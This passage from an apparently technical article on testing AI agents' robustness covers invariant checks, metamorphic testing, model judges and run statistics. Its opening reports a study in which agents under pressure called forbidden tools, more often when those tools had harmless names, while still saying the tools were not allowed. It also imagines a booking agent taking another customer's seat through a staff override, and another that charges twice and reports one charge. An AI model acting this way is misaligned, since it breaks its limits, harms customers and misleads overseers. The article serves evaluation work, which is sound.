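The increase from 18.6% to 46.9% also has two possible explanations, because each message added pressure and gave the agent more opportunities to use the forbidden tool. An agent with a 5% chance of using the tool at each of the 13 stages would have a 49% chance of using it at least once, even if the pressure had no effect. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

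A simple invariant, that the trajectory contains no call to the forbidden tool, catches all of these runs. The check has to use a fixed list of forbidden tools rather than search tool names for suspicious words. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names, average use at the end of the series rose to 64.2%, although the instructions still named the tools and warned against them. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Asking the agent about the rules cannot replace checking its calls, because in more than 99% of cases the models said that the forbidden tool was not allowed.

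The booking agent has no dangerous tools of this kind, but it might have access to a staff override that can take a seat from another customer. If the seat-hold tool is down all day, an agent that uses the override can still produce a Friday ticket with one charge. To catch this, the tester can require that the agent's calls don't change any other customer's booking or seat hold.

It therefore helps to record separately whether a run reached the goal and whether it broke an invariant. Suppose that 100 runs with a discarded payment reply end like this (the numbers are invented):

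| | No invariant broken | Invariant broken |
|---|---|---|
| Friday ticket | 72 | 12 |
| No Friday ticket | 13 | 3 |

The plain success rate is 84%, but it includes 12 runs in which the customer paid twice. The 13 runs that ended with no ticket and no broken invariant count as failures, although in some of them the agent may have told the customer that the payment was unclear and passed the case to a person. An airline would probably prefer those runs to the 12 double charges.

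### Comparing related runs

The checks so far depend on knowing what a correct result looks like. Metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced in 1998, avoids this by running a system on two or more related inputs and checking how the results relate. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, use the standard definition. For a system $f$ and inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, where $n \ge 2$, a metamorphic relation is an implication

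$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_i$ is a relation between the inputs and $\mathcal{R}_o$ a relation between the outputs. The oracle reports a fault when $\mathcal{R}_i$ holds and $\mathcal{R}_o$ doesn't. For example, if $f$ squares a number and $x_2 = -x_1$, then $f(x_1)$ and $f(x_2)$ should be equal. The tester can check this without knowing the correct square.

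For the booking agent, one relation is that a payment timeout should not change the total charge. The clean run costs the customer €60 and the double-charge run €120, so the tester can see that the relation is violated without knowing that €60 is the right price. However, if a bug made the agent charge twice in every run, both totals would be €120 and the relation would hold. Other relations require the result to change. If the fare difference goes up by €20, the charge should go up by €20 too.

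Gupta adapts metamorphic relations to agents by comparing the final states of runs and not the text the agent writes. One rule, $\phi$, changes the task description, and another, $\psi$, specifies how the final states should relate. For most of his relations, the requirement is simply

$$v(S_f, S_0) = v(S'_f, S_0),$$

where $v$ is again the check, $S_0$ the starting state, and $S_f$ and $S'_f$ the final states of the original and reworded runs. This requirement is fairly weak, because two runs that fail in completely different ways satisfy it. In his experiments, Gupta mainly reports how many runs pass $v$, so the relation mostly serves to justify using the same check for every wording.

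### The ReliabilityBench experiment

*ReliabilityBench* tests two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model runs in two scaffolds, ReAct and Reflexion. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step for reflecting on failures.

Each task comes in its original wording and two reworded versions. The light version substitutes synonyms and changes date formats and the order of conditions. The heavier version also adds irrelevant details, corrections and paraphrases. Every combination of model, scaffold, task and wording ran twice with tool faults and twice without, for a total of 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs tested individual types of fault, making 1,280 runs in all.

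Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the heavier rewording, or from 155 to 141 successes in 160 runs. The total for each wording reaches 160 only if it includes runs both with and without tool faults, so 96.9% is not a baseline for undisturbed runs. The runs also cover only 20 tasks, with eight runs per task for each wording, so two tasks that always failed after rewording could account for all 14 extra failures. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 95% to about 89%.

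The other comparisons rest on even smaller differences. With the heavier rewording, Gemini succeeded in 72 of 80 runs with ReAct and 69 of 80 with Reflexion, which is weak evidence for Gupta's conclusion that simpler scaffolds are more robust. Among the faults, rate limits (a service temporarily refusing further calls) had the lowest success rate, at 93.75%, but timeouts, at 98.75%, had only four more successful runs.

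Gupta also claims that the success rate of single runs overestimates reliability by 20–40%, but the largest gaps in his domain and stress results are about 13 points. In the travel and shopping tasks, 87.5% of single runs succeeded, and both runs of a pair succeeded 75% of the time, which is a relative overestimate of about 17%. With heavier rewording and tool faults combined, Gemini's success rate was 84.0%, compared with the 96.9% baseline, which is a relative overestimate of about 15%.

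The domain figures are also slightly puzzling, because five tasks in three wordings give 15 pairs, and 75% of 15 isn't a whole number. The gap can be larger if the agent has to succeed more times in a row. An agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs has only a 66% chance of succeeding four times in a row. But Gupta ran each combination only twice, which is too few to test this.

Both models are also old. The results show that rewording can cause failures even when the correct final state stays the same, but they provide little basis for estimating how often current agents fail this way.

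### How often a violated relation is a false alarm

When a pair of runs violates a relation, the agent may have made a mistake, or the relation may be wrong for those inputs. Cho and colleagues measured how often each happens for language models without tools. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers and tested 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The tasks included answering questions about a text and judging whether a film review was positive. About 18% of the roughly 560,000 tests violated the relation.

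They then examined a sample of violations by hand, giving its size as 937 in one place and 967 in another. The detailed results show that 62% were real faults and 38% were false alarms. Terragni, one of the three researchers, later gave the same figure. The "around 60%" in the introduction could be read as referring to either group. The sample included up to three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation with thousands of violations counted no more than one with three. The share of real faults among all violations could therefore differ from the share in the sample.

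Because the tasks came with correct answers, Cho and colleagues could also compare the relations with an ordinary check of the model's answer to the original input:

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

(The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) The relations flagged only about a quarter of the tests in which the original answer was wrong. In the rest, the model probably often made the same mistake on both inputs. Some of the 11% of tests with a correct original answer and a violated relation are false alarms, but this group is potentially the most useful because an ordinary check of the original answer would not have found a problem.

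False alarms most often came from changes that altered the input too much or too little. For example, one rule for adding typos turned "capital" into "apitpul". Others came from the software that compared the answers, which sometimes counted two ways of saying "unknown" as different.

Comparing final states should avoid much of the second problem for the booking agent, because a ticket for a particular flight is the same however the agent describes it. The comparison doesn't help when a perturbation accidentally changes the meaning of the request. If a paraphrase turns "this Friday" into "next Friday", the two runs should end with different tickets, so an agent that behaves correctly will violate the relation.

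Repeating the test doesn't reliably separate real faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues selected 99,099 tests that had violated the relation and ran each one nine more times. In 28% of these tests, all ten runs violated the relation. Among the violations they had examined by hand, 21% of the real faults recurred in every run, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad change to the input. They used the same changed input in every run, so repetition couldn't correct a bad change. When a test violates the relation every time, the relation may therefore need checking as much as the agent does.

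### From single pairs to distributions

Even a well-designed relation will produce violations if the agent varies from run to run. Suppose that a rewording has no effect, and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs with either wording. If the runs are independent, one run of a pair will succeed and the other fail with probability

$$2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%.$$

In half of these cases, or 9% of all pairs, the original run succeeds and the reworded one fails, which looks as if the rewording caused the failure. If the rewording lowered the success rate to 60%, the same pattern would appear in $0.9 \times 0.4 = 36\%$ of pairs. Seeing it once therefore multiplies the odds that the rewording is this harmful by four. If the tester had expected one rewording in 20 to be this harmful, the probability would rise only from 5% to about 17%.

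In 2007, Guderlei and Mayer proposed statistical metamorphic testing for programs with random output. The tester runs the program many times on each input and compares the distributions of the results. A hypothesis test then shows whether the samples depart from the expected relation by more than chance could easily explain. For inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ with result distributions $F_1$ and $F_2$, a relation of equality becomes

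$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow F_1 = F_2.$$

The tester has to choose which result to measure. If a payment timeout leads to a double charge in 5% of runs, the average charge rises only from €60 to €63. The problem is much easier to see in the share of runs with more than one charge, which rises from 0% to 5%.

Exact equality is often too strict for an agent, since hardly any perturbation will have precisely zero effect. A tester could instead require

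$$p_2 \ge p_1 - \delta,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates of clean and perturbed runs and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable drop. The airline might accept a drop of five points after clumsy rewording but only one after a brief timeout.

A single violation is enough to show that an agent can break an invariant, such as never charging a customer twice. The tester needs more runs only to find out how often the violation happens and whether timeouts make it more likely.

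### Using clean runs as a reference

A tester can also look for anything unusual in a perturbed run without writing a relation first. For example, they can record the total charge, the length of the run and the number of calls to each tool in 20 clean runs, then flag any perturbed run that exceeds the highest clean value for any of these. The agent normally calls the payment tool once in a clean run, so this check flags the double-charge run.

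But a careful agent that looked up the booking after the timeout would stand out too, because it would make one more lookup than usual. After a disturbance, the agent often has to do something that it never does in a clean run. The comparison also misses any mistake that the agent makes in its clean runs.

Some flags will be due to chance. If a perturbation has no effect, a new run still has up to a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding all 20 clean runs on a given measure. With ten independent measures, up to 39% of runs would get at least one flag by chance. Flags are therefore useful for choosing which trajectories to read first, but they are a poor basis for judging a run.

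### Judges who read the trajectory

Some questions about a run are hard to answer with a fixed rule, such as whether the agent explained a problem honestly or asked the customer an unnecessary question. A person can answer these using what Barr and colleagues describe as informal expectations and norms. But reading 1,000 trajectories at five minutes each would take a person about 83 hours, and a second language model can judge them much faster.

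The judge needs the final state as well as the trajectory, as the double-charge run shows. The trajectory contains a timeout error, a second payment call and a receipt for €60. Nothing in it shows that the first payment went through, so a person or a model reading only the trajectory would probably pass the run. If they also had the final state, here the booking system's list of charges, they could see that the customer paid twice and that the message to her is wrong.

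A model judge may also give different verdicts on the same run. Barr and colleagues allow for this with probabilistic oracles, which return a number between 0 and 1. If a judge has a 70% chance of being right about a particular run and its verdicts are independent, the majority of five verdicts will be right 84% of the time. Repeating the judgment doesn't help if the judge consistently gets a certain type of run wrong, for instance because it treats the agent's final message as accurate.

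It's also safer to use a judge that isn't one of the models under test. Sehwag and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the reasons that models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave for using forbidden tools. This doesn't affect their main results, which come from counting tool calls. Cho and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their study, where Hermes 2 made many of the changes to the inputs and then answered the changed inputs.

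### Validating a model judge

Before relying on a model judge, the tester needs to know how often it agrees with people. Two people can independently label a sample of clean and perturbed runs, without knowing the judge's verdicts or which version of the agent produced each run. They will see some perturbations in the trajectory, such as timeout errors, but they don't need to see the injector's log. If they often disagree with each other, the criteria are probably too vague, and no judge can match both of them.

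The validation sample should be separate from the one used to write the judge's instructions. Otherwise, the instructions may fit those runs and work less well on others. Cho and colleagues tuned their text-comparison software on preliminary data, changing the similarity threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 for answers that should match and to 0.4 for answers that should differ. The new thresholds kept 75% of the real faults in that data.

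Simple agreement can be misleading when most runs succeed. Suppose that people label 200 runs and find 180 successes and 20 failures (invented numbers). A judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time without catching a single failure. Suppose another judge catches 14 of the 20 failures and wrongly fails nine of the 180 successes. It agrees with people 92.5% of the time, which looks only slightly better. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

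$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if the judge and the people gave their verdicts independently, each at their usual rates. Kappa is 0 for the judge that passes everything and about 0.61 for the other one.

Kappa combines misses and false alarms, so the tester should also report each separately. The second judge detects 70% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. When failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce a large share of the reported failures. Of the 23 runs this judge marks as failures, nine are successes.

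Clean runs are convenient for checking false alarms, because a person can usually confirm quickly that an ordinary run went well. But the 18 successful clean runs from the baseline are too few, because even if the judge passed all of them, its false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 15%.

To measure how often the judge misses errors, the tester can plant some. They copy the record of a good run, add a second charge and check whether the judge flags it. They can also replace the agent's final message with one that makes the same claims more confidently. If the verdict changes, the judge is reacting to tone.

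With both error rates, the tester can correct the judged failure rate. If the judge detects a share $s$ of failures and has a false-alarm rate $f$, a judged failure rate of $q$ corresponds to a true failure rate of

$$r = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

Suppose the true failure rate is 10% in clean runs and 30% in perturbed runs. The second judge would report 11.5% and 24.5%, so the effect of the perturbation would look like 13 points instead of 20. The formula recovers the true rates, but only if the judge makes mistakes equally often in clean and perturbed runs.

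That may well be false, because a run in which the agent recovers from a fault contains errors and detours that can look like failure. If the false-alarm rate were 15% in perturbed runs, the judge would report a failure rate of 31.5% for them. A tester who used the 5% rate from clean runs would then estimate the true failure rate at 41%, not 30%. The labelled runs therefore need to include enough successful perturbed runs to measure their false-alarm rate separately.

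## Separating the perturbation's effect from ordinary variation

When the booking agent succeeds in a clean run and fails in a perturbed one, the perturbation may not be the cause, because 9% of pairs come out this way by chance. A tester who ran one pair for each of the seven families would have a 48% chance of seeing this at least once, even if the perturbations did no harm.

Selecting tasks by a single clean run causes a similar error. Perturbing tasks that the agent can't do is of little use, so a tester might run every task once and keep only those the agent completes. The kept tasks then have a 100% success rate in the first round. If the agent's real success rate on each of them is 90%, it will on average appear to lose ten points in the next round, even if the tester perturbs nothing. Selecting tasks this way is fine if the tester makes new clean runs for the comparison.

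### Matched runs

In a matched design, the tester runs the same tasks several times with the perturbation and several times without it. For task $i$, let $\hat p_{0,i}$ be the share of clean runs that succeed and $\hat p_{1,i}$ the share of perturbed runs that succeed. The estimated effect is the average drop over $T$ tasks:

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(\hat p_{0,i} - \hat p_{1,i}\right).$$

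When the clean and perturbed runs use the same tasks, task difficulty largely cancels out because a hard task lowers the success rate in both. If the clean runs instead involved simple return tickets and the perturbed runs involved trips with three stopovers, the extra difficulty would look like an effect of the perturbation.

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), a study of scientific agents in long conversations, uses a design of this kind. Clean and perturbed runs share the same model, settings and number of repetitions. The perturbed runs are live, so everything after the disturbance can change. The graders aren't told which model they are grading or whether a run is clean. They grade each perturbed run only from the first disturbed turn onwards, and the clean run over the same turns. For the booking agent, this would exclude the first six stages, which a payment timeout can't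 affect and which would otherwise dilute the comparison.

Sometimes a run fails for technical reasons, such as a crash of the test machine. If a task's result is missing from one round, *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), which repeats 150 function-calling tasks, drops that task from every round so that both sides of a comparison still contain the same tasks. The audit also found that the difference between two rounds varied about $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as the score of a single round, as expected if rounds are independent. So although clean and perturbed runs need to cover the same tasks, there is nothing to gain from pairing them by run number, such as clean run 3 with perturbed run 3.

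Suppose the booking agent succeeds in 18 of 20 clean runs and 14 of 20 runs with a timeout. The success rate drops by 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a gain of about 5 points to a drop of about 43. Twenty runs per condition are too few to rule out chance as the cause of a drop this large.

### New variants or repeated ones

A family such as date wording contains many variants. With a budget of 20 perturbed runs, the tester could run 20 wordings once each or four wordings five times each. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) works out which is better.

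Let $p_V$ be the agent's true success rate on variant $V$. Perturbed runs vary for two reasons. Some variants are harder than others, and the spread between them is $\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}(p_V)$. The agent also varies on any given variant, on average by $\nu = \mathbb{E}[p_V(1-p_V)]$. If the tester runs each variant $K$ times, the success rate measured on one randomly drawn variant has variance

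$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\nu}{K}.$$

Averaging over $N$ independent variants divides this by $N$. Since the total number of runs is $R = NK$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{\nu}{K}\right) = \frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R}.$$

For a fixed $R$, this grows with $K$ whenever the variants differ. The best choice is therefore $K = 1$, a new variant for every run. A single run gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of its variant's success probability, $p_V$.

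Suppose half of the date wordings always work and the other half work 60% of the time. The average success rate is 80%, with $\sigma^2 = 0.04$ and $\nu = 0.12$. With $R = 20$, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 0.089 for 20 wordings run once each, 0.126 for four wordings run five times each, and 0.214 for a single wording run 20 times. With five runs per wording, the tester would need 40 runs to match the precision of 20 different wordings run once each.

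This argument needs two adjustments in practice. First, a person may have to check each new variant. If making and checking one takes as much effort as $c$ runs, the best number of repetitions is about $\sqrt{c\nu/\sigma^2}$, which is three in this example when $c = 3$. Second, the formula assumes that the tester draws from a large population of variants. The timeout family has only eight, one for each stage, and a schedule with three runs per stage covers all of them. The choice of variants then adds no variance, so the total is just $\nu/R$.

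Repeating a single variant is still the right way to confirm or diagnose a particular failure. If "in four days" fails once, the tester can't tell whether the agent always misreads it or was unlucky. Another 20 runs with exactly that wording would help the tester find out. The first failure shouldn't be counted with those runs, because it is the reason the tester chose that wording.

### How many runs

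The number of runs depends mainly on how small a drop the tester wants to detect. Two conventions are common. The test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time when there is no effect, and it should have 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a drop of the chosen size. If the success rate falls from $p_0$ to $p_1$ and $\bar p$ is the average of the two, the number of independent runs per condition is approximately

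$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}.$$

For a fall from 90% to 80%, this gives 199 clean and 199 perturbed runs.

| Success rate falls from 90% to | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 60% | 32 |
| 70% | 62 |
| 80% | 199 |
| 85% | 686 |

With only 20 runs per condition, the tester would detect a fall to 80% about one time in seven. A result that isn't statistically significant is therefore weak evidence that the perturbation is harmless.

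Testers of large benchmarks often count in rounds, with every task run once per round. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference on their 500 tasks takes about nine rounds per agent, or 4,500 runs. A one-point difference takes 36 rounds, while they say a ten-point difference might show up in one. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, similarly found that a few attempts are enough to pick a good piece of work, but ranking different combinations of agent and model takes tens of runs.

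*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, ignoring any difference smaller than the local run-to-run spread. This is sensible, if anything too lenient, when comparing two single rounds, but too strict for averages over many rounds. For example, the figure of 36 rounds is based on a spread of 1.5 points between rounds, yet that many rounds are enough to detect a difference of one point.

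### Runs of the same task

The figure of 199 assumes independent runs, which is roughly true when every run of a single task starts from a fresh state. The assumption fails when the tester pools several tasks and wants to generalise to others like them. Suppose the airline tests ten kinds of flight change, 20 times each. If one of them involves tickets for infants and the agent can't handle those, all 20 runs of that task fail, and the tester has learned about only one difficult task.

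The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures this. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. With $m$ runs per task, the variance of the overall success rate is larger than for independent runs by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

For $\rho = 0.2$ and $m = 20$, the factor is 4.8, so 200 runs are worth about 42 independent ones.

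*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a planned experiment with 144 tasks and 864 runs per condition. Runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes, so at an intraclass correlation of about 0.2, the 864 runs give about as much information as 400 to 550 independent ones. That is enough to detect a difference of eight to ten points. Showing that an effect is smaller than five points might take about 1,500 effective pairs.

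The factor is too pessimistic for a matched comparison, because a difficult task lowers both success rates. What remains is the variation in the drop itself, since a timeout may be harmless in one task and disastrous in another. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the true drop between tasks, and $\nu_0$ and $\nu_1$ the average variance of a clean and a perturbed run within a task. With $T$ tasks and $n$ runs per task in each condition, the average drop has variance

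$$\frac{\tau^2}{T} + \frac{\nu_0 + \nu_1}{Tn}.$$

More runs of the same tasks reduce only the second term. Suppose $\tau = 0.15$ and $\nu_0 + \nu_1 = 0.25$ (invented numbers), with 200 runs per condition. The standard error is 5.9 percentage points with ten tasks run 20 times each, and 4.3 with 40 tasks run five times each. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also notes that additional runs per task bring diminishing returns, and warns that the usual intervals can be too narrow when there are few tasks.

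The tester can calculate an interval without knowing $\tau$ by resampling whole tasks, as *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) does with combinations of task and model. For a test of one agent on 40 tasks, a program draws 40 tasks at random, allowing repeats. It keeps all the clean and perturbed runs of each drawn task and calculates the average drop. After 10,000 repetitions, the interval spans the middle 95% of these averages.

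This interval is right for conclusions about other tasks of the same kind. If the tester cares only about the tasks in the test, they can keep the list fixed and resample the runs within each task, which usually gives a narrower interval. With a single task, such as moving one ticket from Thursday to Friday, the tester can't resample tasks, so the result applies only to that task, no matter how many runs they do.

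Runs can also depend on each other because they share an environment. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) has eight agents interacting in each run and uses the same correction factor, here $1 + 7\rho$. If the eight always drift in the same direction, they count as one observation. Booking agents that compete for seats in one simulated system would have this problem, so each agent needs its own copy of the system.

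### Coding agents in rewritten repositories

Mahmud and colleagues put most of this into practice. They tested whether agents that fix problems in real software still succeed when the surrounding code looks different but does the same thing. They rewrote the code with a random selection from 14 kinds of change. Some alter existing code, such as turning `a < b` into `b > a`, swapping the two branches of a condition, or renaming a local variable. Others insert code that has no effect, such as a plausibly named method that does nothing.

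Each variant combines three kinds of change and can alter thousands of places. The sampler gets no feedback from the agent, so it doesn't search for the most damaging variant as an attacker would. It skips any place where it can't establish that the change is safe. Mahmud and colleagues also ran the projects' own test suites on each kind of change separately, but they didn't test the finished variants, so a combination that breaks something could have gone undetected and unfairly lowered the success rate.

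They used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of longer programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all 54 before, but the baseline came from new clean runs, which avoids the selection error described above. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B, each in two scaffolds. Mini-SWE agent gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode has many tools and can delegate work to other agents. Each model-scaffold pair attempted each task 20 times in its original form and once in each of 20 variants, for a total of 17,280 runs.

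Success rates fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The 95% interval excluded zero in six combinations, but no pair of model and scaffold had a significant drop on both benchmarks. These intervals treat the 54 tasks as fixed, so they cover only the variation between runs, not the choice of tasks. The largest average drop was 6.7 points, for Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. Three of the 26 tasks account for about two thirds of it, so the average could easily have been much smaller with a different selection of tasks.

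| | Clean success, mini-SWE agent | Average drop (points) | Clean success, OpenCode | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 89.05% | 1.34 | 81.20% | 1.88 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 76.35% | 1.88 | 79.33% | 3.65 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the simpler scaffold is consistently more robust. The averages support this, but Opus 4.5 is an exception on SWE-bench Pro. It lost 6.7 points with mini-SWE agent, while the other three models lost about 0.3 points on average. With OpenCode, Opus 4.5 had the smallest drop of the four.

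The ranking of models by robustness also changed with the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE agent, the least of any model, and 5.5 points with OpenCode, the most. MiniMax's loss fell from 2.7 points to 0.5. Some of this change is probably noise. If we assume that the variance within a task averages 0.05, the standard error is about 1.3 points for each drop on this benchmark and about 1.9 for the difference between two drops. Chance would then be an unlikely explanation for Qwen's change of 5.3 points but a plausible one for MiniMax's change of 2.2. Either way, a tester who wants to know how robust a model is in a particular scaffold needs to test it in that scaffold.

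A table of success rates alone would not have shown any of this. In three of the four combinations of scaffold and benchmark, the models ranked in the same order before and after the rewrites. In the fourth, two models that were 0.2 points apart swapped places.

### Fourteen results out of 432

The experiment also produced an interval for each task with each model-scaffold pair. Of these 432 intervals (54 tasks times eight pairs), only 14 exclude zero.

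An exact 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time. If the rewrites had no effect on any task, about 22 of 432 exact intervals would exclude zero. Only 14 do here, so they are no evidence that those particular tasks became harder. Some of the 14 show improvements. On one task, MiniMax with OpenCode did 55 points better after the rewrites, and Qwen with mini-SWE agent did 35 points better.

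The count is below 22 partly because the intervals are wider than they need to be when success rates are close to 100%. Even if all 20 runs succeed in both conditions, the interval extends 16 points either side of zero. The success rate has to change by about 25 points or more for the interval to exclude zero.

But overall, rewriting the code did hurt these agents somewhat. Across the 432 comparisons, the success rate fell in 144, rose in 79, and stayed the same in the rest. If the rewrites had no effect, rises and falls would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Six of the 16 averages also had intervals that excluded zero, whereas chance alone would produce about one in 20. The data don't show which individual tasks the rewrites made harder.

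The booking agent's tester has the same problem on a smaller scale. With seven families and a separate test at the 5% level for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30% if the tests are independent. The Holm–Bonferroni correction keeps that chance at 5% or below. The tester sorts the p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) from smallest to largest. The smallest has to be below 0.05/7, the next below 0.05/6, and so on, and the tester stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Suppose the three smallest are 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03. All three are below 0.05, but only the first passes, because the second is above 0.05/6 (about 0.0083) and the tester stops there.

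Stricter thresholds also make real effects easier to miss. When more runs are feasible, it often works better to treat the first results as candidates and test them again with new runs. Forty new runs for each of the 14 candidates would take 560 runs, about 3% of the original experiment. The new estimates will generally be smaller than the first ones, because the largest observed changes tend to be inflated by chance.

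### Points, ratios, repeated success and cost

Agents with different clean success rates can rank differently depending on how the tester expresses the drop. In this invented example, both agents lose ten points:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, clean and perturbed | 90%, 80% | 40%, 30% |
| Difference | 10 points | 10 points |
| Ratio of success rates | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Increase in failures | 100% | 17% |
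| Four successes in a row | 66%, 41% | 2.6%, 0.8% |

Agent A is more robust by the ratio, but its failures have doubled, while agent B's have gone up by a sixth. For an airline, the difference in points is the most direct measure of how many extra customers will have a problem. For both agents, it is ten more failures per 100 affected runs.

The last row is pass^k, the probability that all of $k$ runs of a task succeed, here with $k = 4$. Gupta, who takes the measure from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, combines it with the strength of rewording and of tool faults to describe an agent's reliability under all three. If $c$ of $n$ runs of a task succeed, an unbiased estimate is

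$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With 18 successes in 20 runs, this gives 63% for $k = 4$. The tester calculates this value for each task and then averages over the tasks.

The order matters because pass^k depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^4 of 66%. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth has the same average success rate, but a pass^4 of 90%. Pass^k is therefore useful for finding agents that are unpredictable on tasks they can do. It also makes drops look larger, since agent A's ten-point drop becomes a 25-point drop. A customer who changes one flight needs only one success, so the ordinary success rate describes her risk better.

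For perturbed runs, the tester also has to say whether the $k$ runs share a variant. In the earlier example with two kinds of date wording, two runs both succeed 68% of the time if they use the same wording and 64% of the time if they use different random wordings.

Comparing costs can reveal effects that success rates miss. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs cost 4.0% to 22.9% more after the rewrites for all eight pairs of model and scaffold, and every interval excludes zero. On SWE-bench Pro, the cost rose by 8.8% to 12.6% with OpenCode and hardly changed with mini-SWE agent. Comparing only successful runs prevents long failed runs from determining the result, but it could leave out the hardest variants. Mahmud and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with all runs and found much the same pattern.

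Step count is a poor measure of cost. Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent took about 20% fewer steps on the rewritten SWE-bench Verified tasks, but it wrote more than twice as much in each step, and its total cost rose by 4%.

A perturbation can also change how an agent works without changing whether it succeeds. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this. The test calculates the average similarity between the action sequences of two clean runs, of two perturbed runs, and of a clean run and a perturbed one. The test statistic is the sum of the first two averages minus twice the third, and should be about zero if the perturbation changes nothing. With invented averages of 0.87, 0.80 and 0.70, the statistic would be 0.27.

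This comparison needs at least two clean runs per task, because a single clean run has no other to be compared with. The description of their experiments mentions only one. They also propose a test of the agents' outputs that starts by assuming perfect consistency. An agent with ordinary variation will eventually fail that test even without a perturbation, so a failure doesn't show that the perturbation had an effect. A difference in the actions also isn't necessarily bad, as with the extra booking lookup after a payment timeout.

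### A ratio with a ceiling

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness with a ratio that can't exceed 1:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{pert}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right),$$

where $\text{Acc}_0$ is the share of clean runs that succeed and $\text{Acc}_{\text{pert}}$ the share of perturbed runs. They calculate it separately for tool faults, for changes in the format of data and tools, and for rewordings of the request, and then average the three. Their tasks are 26 airline requests from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each request, with typos and abbreviations such as "pls".

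Format changes, like faults, reduced most models' performance only slightly, so rewording caused most of the differences between models. Rewording had little effect on most of the leading models on the airline tasks, but it substantially reduced several models' performance on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request allows only a few sensible sequences of tool calls, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to a completely different web search. Robustness had no clear relationship with the difficulty of the GAIA questions.

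The agents may have scored highly under faults partly because they met so few. In the published pseudocode, the injector picks 20% of calls for a fault but retries each of these up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success on successive tries. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so the agent sees a fault in only about 2% of its calls. An agent that makes eight calls would meet at least one fault in about 16% of runs, compared with 83% if every injected fault reached it.

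Results from the study also appear on Princeton's public Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) website. In HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)*, which still includes tasks with known errors, the eight most robust agents have ratios between 0.97 and 1.00 for faults and between 0.84 and 1.00 for rewording.

A weak agent can score high on such a ratio. According to Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku*, the 2024 model completed 20.5% of the 26 airline tasks and has a robustness score of 0.979. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2* lists a success rate of 60.3% and a robustness score of 0.922. With reworded requests, GPT-5.2 has a ratio of 0.872, so it still succeeded about 53% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku has a ratio of 1.000, but its success rate on those requests is presumably not far above 20%.

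The ratios for weak agents are also very imprecise. Success rates of 20.5% and 60.3% fit 78 runs (three per task) better than 130 (five per task). With 78 independent runs in each condition, the ratio for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time would have a standard error of about 0.3.

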